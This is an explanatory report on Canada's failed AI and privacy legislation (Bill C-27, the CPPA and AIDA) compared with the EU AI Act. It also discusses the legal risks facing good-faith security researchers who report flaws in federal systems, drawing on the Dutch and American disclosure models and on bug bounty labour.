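Most of the duties in Bill C-27 concerned records, risk reduction and disclosure. Under the CPPA, an organization would have had to publish a general account of its automated decision systems and, on request, explain a decision that significantly affected someone. A department official called these "transparency requirements" in a record on openparliament.ca.

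Tessono and colleagues argued that such duties do not prevent violations of rights. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that software had scored the applicant's facial expressions, and the CPPA would not have let the applicant demand another decision. The criticism is less fair to AIDA, which would also have required companies to reduce the risks of high-impact systems and allowed the minister to stop one that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. But that power would have applied only to systems that companies had themselves classified as high-impact. Tessono and colleagues noted that this gave companies a reason to avoid the classification.

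Quebec's privacy law goes further than the CPPA would have by providing for human review of fully automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Sookman observed that the CPPA would have covered more systems than either law, because it included software that only assists a human and extended to predictions and recommendations. More people would therefore have received an explanation under the CPPA, but fewer of them would have had a way to act on it.

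The authors were equally doubtful about anonymization. The CPPA did not apply to anonymized information, but they cited a 2019 study in which 15 demographic attributes were enough to re-identify 99.98 percent of people in a supposedly anonymous dataset. The CPPA's definition of anonymization partly addresses this concern because it required that no one be identifiable "by any means". AIDA would have governed anonymized data in AI systems, but it left the method of anonymization to regulations.

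### The proposed bans and the EU's law

The 2022 report recommended that Parliament prohibit three uses of AI: automated biometric identification, especially in public places, with very limited exceptions at most; systems that exploit vulnerable people, such as children or people with disabilities; and social scoring, in which public authorities rate people on their behaviour and treat them worse as a result. The report also recommended that individuals be able to object to automated processing of their data and to appeal decisions.

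They asked for children to have special legal status and strong protection by default, above all against commercial use of their data. They cited evidence that Facebook had let advertisers target users as young as 13 with advertisements for alcohol, drugs and extreme weight loss. Their model was a British code that makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in designing online services. The CPPA partly did this by treating all personal information about minors as sensitive, as Charland and colleagues explain, but AIDA had no equivalent provision.

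The authors measured Canada against the EU's draft AI Act. The final version became law in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

| Issue | AIDA as tabled | 2022 report | EU AI Act as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by government | Exempt at the federal level | Covered | Covered, except for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes |
| Biometric identification | No ban | Ban, with very limited exceptions at most | Ban on real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions |
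| Exploiting vulnerable people | No ban | Ban | Ban if it distorts behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | No ban | Ban on unjustified scoring by public authorities | Ban on unjustified scoring by public or private bodies |
| Challenging a decision | No individual right | Rights to object and appeal | Right to complain to a regulator and, for many high-risk systems, to an explanation |
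| Children | No special rules | Special status and strong default protection | Age is a protected vulnerability, and providers of high-risk systems must consider effects on minors |

The EU's ban on social scoring went further than Stevens and co-authors had asked, because it included private companies. The EU also banned the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, which is how Clearview built its product. Its rules on identification itself were considerably more permissive than the ban Stevens and co-authors proposed. Police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack, normally with prior authorization. They may also search recorded footage under separate conditions.

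Canada's 2023 amendments would have listed biometric identification and police use as high-impact instead of banning them, so companies could have sold such systems if they managed the risks. The amendments made an exception for identity checks that a person consents to, such as a face scan to unlock a banking app. The 2022 report did not clearly make this distinction, and a ban on all "unique identification" might have unintentionally covered such checks.

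The proposed bans on social scoring by the state and face recognition by federal police also fit poorly with the bill's scope, because AIDA did not apply to the federal government. Unless Parliament removed this exemption, a ban could have stopped companies from supplying these systems but not federal institutions from building their own.

### Stevens's work on facial recognition

The proposed ban on biometric identification continued an argument Stevens had been making for some time. Stevens and Sonja Solomun, another co-author of the 2022 report, had written *Facing the Realities of Facial Recognition Technology*, which made recommendations for the Privacy Act. *Now You See Me?* dealt with police use of facial recognition, and Stevens also worked with Brandusescu on how public bodies buy it. In April 2022 Stevens, Ana Qarri, Sam Andrey and Joe Masoodi published a study of whether to use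 facial recognition to protect Parliament Hill.

Tessono and colleagues cite several of these works when they say they had "repeatedly urged" Canadian policymakers to prohibit police and other public safety bodies from using facial recognition to identify individuals. They cite the Parliament Hill study for the claim that algorithmic systems can violate many rights quickly, on a large scale and without people noticing. The earlier focus on the Privacy Act made legal sense because that act binds the RCMP, and AIDA would not have.

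Two arguments support the ban. The first is that the systems misidentify people of some races more often than others. A member of Parliament, in a record on openparliament.ca, cited a 2019 American federal study in which Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. That was the largest gap, and its size varied with the algorithm and the type of search. A government worried only about errors could therefore require testing and reject the worst systems, much as the 2023 amendments proposed.

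The other argument is that algorithmic systems can identify people who have a right to remain anonymous, and can track their relationships, travel or political preferences. Better accuracy makes this problem worse, so testing cannot solve it. This is the stronger argument for a ban, though it applies more clearly to scanning crowds than to searching for one missing child.

The 2022 report extends the concern about marginalized people beyond face recognition. Software that assesses eligibility for welfare or humanitarian aid can discriminate by income or location, and systems that infer character from faces revive the discredited practice of physiognomy. A 2021 submission by Stevens and Vivek Krishnamurthy called for a human rights approach to Canada's planned law on online harms.

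### The case for a narrower law

Sookman was the most persistent critic of AIDA's breadth. Sookman (2024) argued that Canada should wait and follow large trading partners such as the United States and the United Kingdom, since many G7 countries had rejected the EU's approach. In *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* (2023), Sookman objected that the amended bill treated whole classes of use as high-impact without requiring evidence of harm. Cabinet could also have added classes without considering the effects on trade or innovation.

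The same concern applies to the CPPA. Sookman pointed out that its duty to explain decisions could extend to fraud detection, cybersecurity, medical devices and self-driving vehicles, many of which already have their own regulators. Duplicate rules could raise costs and make Canadian AI products less competitive. But Sookman also told INDU that AIDA failed to protect the public and hindered innovation, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told* (2023). Sookman (2023) had asked whether exempting the public sector was part of the failure to protect the public.

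These predictions about cost are not backed by measurements of how far the rules would have slowed adoption. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, a 2025 article on AIDA's failure, also expresses scepticism that AI will deliver the benefits its supporters promise. The cost objection applies more to some of the authors' proposals than to others. A broad definition with duties to explain and document would affect thousands of ordinary businesses, while a ban on identifying people in public places would affect only a few suppliers and their customers.

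Herbosch (2026) rejects both sweeping ethical mandates and regulatory inaction, and favours narrow procedural rules such as thorough documentation and clear accountability. These rules would be useful for hiring software, because good records would help a rejected applicant or a regulator prove discrimination. They would do less for someone whom the police identify at a protest, because that person would lose the ability to attend anonymously even if the records were complete and the match correct.

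## Legal protection for people who report security flaws

In 2021, a year before the AI bill, Stevens and three colleagues at the Cybersecure Policy Exchange studied what happens to outsiders who find a security flaw in a government computer system and want it fixed. Canadian law gave these people little protection then, and it has changed little since.

Someone who discovers a security flaw can keep quiet, publish it, sell it or tell the system's owner privately. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a set procedure for telling the owner. The finder reports the flaw, the organization checks and fixes it, and the details become public afterwards. Good-faith security research means testing a system to get its flaws fixed, while causing as little harm as possible.

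### The 2021 report

In *See Something, Say Something*, Stevens, Tran and colleagues (2021) asked whether Canada gave researchers a workable way to report flaws in federal systems. They reviewed academic work, legislation and government policies, and held two workshops with security specialists from industry, government, universities and civil society. The Department of National Defence funded the project.

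Their international scan covered the members of the G20 and a few other countries, including the Netherlands, New Zealand and Singapore. They checked whether each government had a distinct and clear process for reporting flaws in its own systems. They also recorded who could use the process, what rules testers had to follow, whether testers could receive credit or payment, and whether the government published the flaws afterwards. Sixty percent of G20 members had a clear process. Canada had neither a clear process nor a legal or policy framework for good-faith research. In Canada they found only an ad hoc disclosure policy for COVID Alert, the federal exposure notification app.

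The scan recorded which governments had published a procedure but not how quickly they fixed flaws, so it cannot show that Canada's systems were less secure than those of other countries. The authors expect a benefit because outside researchers work on many different systems and so notice things that an organization's own testers miss.

### A flaw in a federal website

Suppose someone applying for a benefit on a federal website notices that changing one digit in the page's address brings up a stranger's application. To confirm this, the applicant tries two more numbers, sees two more files, and then writes to the government.

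The main legal risk is section 342.1 of the Criminal Code, which prohibits unauthorized use of a computer if the person acts fraudulently and "without colour of right". Colour of right is an honest belief, even a mistaken one, that one is entitled to do something. Stevens and colleagues noted that courts had spent considerable time working out what these two conditions require. Molnar (2025), in *Securing Public Interest Cybersecurity Researchers in Canadian Universities*, explains that courts deciding whether someone acted fraudulently have asked mainly whether the person used the computer intentionally and knew that the use was unauthorized. The accused need not have thought the use blameworthy.

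On that reading, the applicant's first discovery was an accident and probably not a crime. The next two attempts are riskier because they were deliberate and made without permission, but they also turned a suspicion into a useful report. A lawyer could argue that a page open to anyone who types its address is not off limits, but the applicant cannot know in advance whether a court would agree.

Stevens and colleagues list other charges that testers could face, depending on their methods: mischief, for damaging data or overloading a system; interception of private communications; possession of hacking tools; and identity fraud, for impersonating someone to get in.

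The Copyright Act would matter if the applicant then broke the encryption in, for example, the department's mobile app, because the act prohibits getting around a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Stevens and colleagues thought that its exceptions for encryption research and security testing might help, but Molnar points out that these have conditions. Encryption researchers must have obtained the work lawfully and must inform the copyright owner, while security testers need the consent of whoever owns or administers the computer. An outsider probing a department's servers lacks that consent, though someone testing the app on their own phone arguably has it. Molnar found no Canadian case that defines how far the exceptions go.

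Whistleblower laws would probably not help, because they generally protect employees and contractors who report a violation of the law. The applicant is neither an employee nor a contractor, and a security flaw is not in itself a violation.

In 2021, even the reporting form was discouraging. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment, invited reports of "cyber incidents", which it defined as unauthorized attempts to enter or alter a system. Its website advised visitors to contact the police about criminal incidents. In May of that year, a new form included a box for identified vulnerabilities, but users still had to start by reporting a cyber incident.

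It is hard to judge how likely prosecution is. Neither Stevens and colleagues nor Molnar describes a Canadian prosecution of someone who reported a flaw in good faith, and Molnar considers the criminal risk minimal for research in an ethical and controlled setting. The argument for reform is therefore mostly about deterrence, because people who cannot tell whether they have committed a crime may not report the flaws they find. This is plausible, but neither work measures how often it happens.

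### The Dutch and American models

The Dutch approach grew partly out of a dispute over a transit card. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University discovered that the supposedly random numbers protecting a widely used smart card chip were not random. They could clone cards, travel free and enter government buildings. They warned the manufacturer, NXP, and the Dutch government in March and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court to block publication and lost. The court held that the researchers lacked criminal intent and that the danger came from the chip's design, not from their work.

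The Dutch government issued guidance on disclosing security flaws in 2013. The country's National Cyber Security Centre encourages organizations to have a disclosure procedure but does not require one, and it acts as an intermediary when an organization fails to respond. The centre tries to resolve flaws reported to it within 60 days and offers rewards ranging from a T-shirt to €300.

Dutch prosecutors follow a policy letter, updated in December 2020, that asks three questions:

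- Did the person act for a substantial social interest?
- Did the person do no more than was necessary?
- Did the person go to the appropriate organization before telling anyone else?

If the answers are yes, prosecutors will in principle not open a criminal investigation, even if the organization has no disclosure policy. In 2020 the Dutch researcher Victor Gevers found that the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account was "MAGA2020!". Gevers changed nothing in the account and tried to warn Trump's campaign before going to the press. The prosecutor concluded that this was research in the public interest and exempt from criminal liability.

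The American model depends more on permission. A binding directive required federal agencies to publish disclosure policies by March 2021, with exceptions for national security systems and some defence and intelligence systems. In its policy, each agency must list the systems people may test, allow anonymous reports and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith efforts to comply. The benefits applicant could check whether the website was listed and which tests the agency allowed, but the promise would be of little use if the site was not listed.

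Stevens and colleagues contrasted this focus on authorization with the Dutch focus on motive and conduct. The two models have since moved closer together. According to Molnar, a 2022 policy of the US Department of Justice explicitly discourages prosecuting good-faith security research. The US Supreme Court had already narrowed the main federal hacking law in 2021. It ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded authorized access, because the officer was allowed to use the database. Canadian courts have interpreted unauthorized use more broadly.

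### A promise not to prosecute and a change in the law

Stevens and colleagues offered the federal government two ways to protect researchers. Parliament could amend section 342.1 to say when good-faith research is not a crime, or the attorney general could direct federal prosecutors to apply the three Dutch questions before prosecuting. A 2018 directive set a precedent by limiting when federal prosecutors may pursue people for not disclosing that they have HIV.

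They also recommended disclosure procedures for federal systems, which would themselves give some protection. Each of the three measures would affect the benefits applicant differently.

| Measure | What it would change | What risk would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy | The applicant has permission to test within the policy's terms | Tests that go beyond the terms, and systems without a policy |
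| Directive to prosecutors | Prosecutors normally leave good-faith research alone | The act may still be a crime, the owner can still sue, and a later attorney general can withdraw the directive |
| Exception in the Criminal Code | Research that meets the conditions is not a crime | Lawsuits, copyright claims, and disputes over whether the research met the conditions |

A federal directive is quicker than amending the Criminal Code because it needs no vote in Parliament, but it would not bind the provincial prosecutors who handle most Criminal Code cases. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged that their proposed directive would apply in the territories and that provincial attorneys general would need to adopt it too. Molnar proposes a federal directive as an interim measure that would bring "immediate relief", but it might do little for an applicant in Toronto unless Ontario adopted it. An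 amendment would apply across the country.

Molnar would follow the directive with a public interest exception in the Criminal Code and provincial laws to shield researchers from lawsuits. Lawsuits are a particular concern for university researchers, who often take commercial software apart to see what it does with people's data. To get the software, they usually have to accept terms of service that may forbid taking it apart. Molnar knows of no Canadian case in which a software company successfully sued a good-faith researcher on these grounds, partly because the company would have to prove damages. But a threat to sue can delay publication even if the claim is weak. Four provinces have laws that let defendants seek early dismissal of lawsuits meant to silence them, but no one has yet used these laws to protect cybersecurity research. Molnar adds that Canadian universities have largely neglected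 to adopt their own disclosure policies.

### Could protection shelter intruders?

Legal protection might also help people who don't deserve it. An intruder caught with stolen files could claim that they were testing the system and were about to report the flaw.

The Dutch and American rules address this concern by basing protection on what the person did. Copying an entire database when one record would prove the flaw fails the Dutch test of necessity. The Dutch centre's own policy also forbids testers to install malware, copy or change data, enter a system repeatedly, guess passwords by brute force, trick employees or overload a service. The American policies have similar limits. Even the benefits applicant, who opened two extra files to be sure, might violate the ban on repeated access.

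A prompt report is useful evidence of good faith because a thief would seldom make one, but it is not conclusive. Someone could steal data and then report the flaw as cover. Legal protection would not extend to the theft, but investigators would still have to detect it, as they would if researchers had no protection.

Some people would prefer to vet researchers in advance. Steve Waterhouse, a former information security officer at the Department of National Defence, told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that people who work on government systems need a security check and legal authorization. Stevens and colleagues thought such limits should be rare and gave invitation-only tests of military systems as an example. Vetting makes sense for people who receive access to internal systems. For public websites, it would exclude people who find a flaw by chance and would not stop intruders, who have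 no reason to apply.

The authors were more worried about agencies that invite reports before they can deal with them. If an agency responds too slowly, a frustrated researcher may publish the flaw while attackers can still exploit it. They therefore recommended a pilot program, beginning with a limited set of systems.

### Keeping reports away from intelligence work

A researcher who reports a flaw expects the government to fix it. But the Communications Security Establishment both defends federal systems and gathers foreign intelligence, and it can use unfixed flaws to break into other people's systems. It uses a procedure called the "equities management framework" to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Stevens and colleagues could not tell whether flaws the public reported might go through this procedure. They wanted Canada to exclude these reports from it, as the United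 States had done for reports under its agencies' disclosure policies.

They cited the WannaCry attack of 2017 as a warning. The US National Security Agency had exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft. After an anonymous group published the agency's code, attackers used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, including some in hospitals and banks, at an estimated cost of $4 billion. The attack is good evidence that keeping flaws secret is dangerous, but the agency had not learned of this one from an outside researcher. The more direct argument for their proposal is that at least one person outside government already knows about a reported flaw and may tell others or publish it.

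### Bug bounties and the people who earn them

Some organizations pay for reports of security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Ryan Ellis, a communication scholar at Northeastern University, and Stevens examined bounties as a form of work in *Bounty Everything*, a 2022 study for Data & Society. They based the study on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, which hosted its launch.

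Ellis and Stevens describe bug bounty work as piecework. Companies pay hackers for each bug, on terms that vary greatly between companies. Most of the work now goes through platforms that connect hackers with companies. Interviewees said bounty programs seemed willing to include a diverse workforce, but without giving these workers the job security and access that a company's core security staff have.

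The authors also argue that badly designed programs can make software worse. A company that can buy bug reports from people in insecure jobs around the world may feel less pressure to find its mistakes before release, which leaves its products in what they call "perpetual beta". In a forum post, *Report Launch*, Stevens described an industry that "encloses flaws and relies on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems".

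Interviews are a good way to learn about working conditions, and the criticism applies most clearly to people who depend on bounties for their income. Others hunt for bugs alongside a salaried job, or to learn. It is harder to establish from interviews whether bounties lead companies to release less secure software, because that would require comparing companies that use bounties with companies that do not. *The platformization of cybersecurity*, a 2025 paper, takes up the labour argument and cites Ellis and Stevens among studies that show how platforms turn hackers into gig workers.

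A bounty program also gives hackers permission to test, but the company decides which systems and methods to include. A hacker who relies on that company for income has little power to object if the limits are too narrow. In their 2021 report, Stevens and colleagues thought payment could encourage people to report flaws to the government instead of selling them elsewhere, but they warned about procurement rules and the labour rights of an outside workforce.

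Technology companies have tried extending bounties beyond security. The launch event also featured a report by Josh Kenway and Camille François for the Algorithmic Justice League on whether bounties could help people find and report harm caused by algorithms.

### The position in 2026

The federal government has accepted part of the 2021 report's advice. In its first cyber security strategy for all departments, published in 2024, it promised a government-wide program that would include coordinated disclosure, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada centralizing cybersecurity efforts of federal IT departments*. It set aside $11.1 million over five years for the whole strategy. In the strategy, the government admitted that departments were making only marginal progress in cyber security and that only a quarter had run a simulated attack exercise in 2021–22. The 2021 report's advice to start with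 a pilot still looks sensible.

In November 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published its *Government of Canada Guideline on Vulnerability Management*. The guideline recommends that departments set up a disclosure process with clear rules for outside reports and review each report within five business days. This would help the benefits applicant get an answer. But the government presents the document as guidance, whereas American agencies must follow a binding directive, and no guideline can create an exception to the Criminal Code.

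Canada does not appear to have since adopted a binding disclosure policy for all departments or amended section 342.1 to protect researchers. It also did not take part when American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies issued joint advice on disclosure programs to software developers and online service providers in July 2026 (Sivesind, 2026, *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*).

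Several European countries have gone further and changed their laws. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who test systems without permission if they mean no harm, do only what is necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and do not publish without the authority's consent. Portugal added a similar exception to its cybercrime law in December 2025. France's 2016 Law for a Digital Republic does not make the testing legal, but it lets the national cybersecurity agency keep a good-faith reporter's identity confidential and exempts it from having to refer the person to prosecutors.

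The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. Canadian companies that sell there will have to comply, so a Canadian researcher may soon find it easier to report a flaw in a commercial product than in a federal website.
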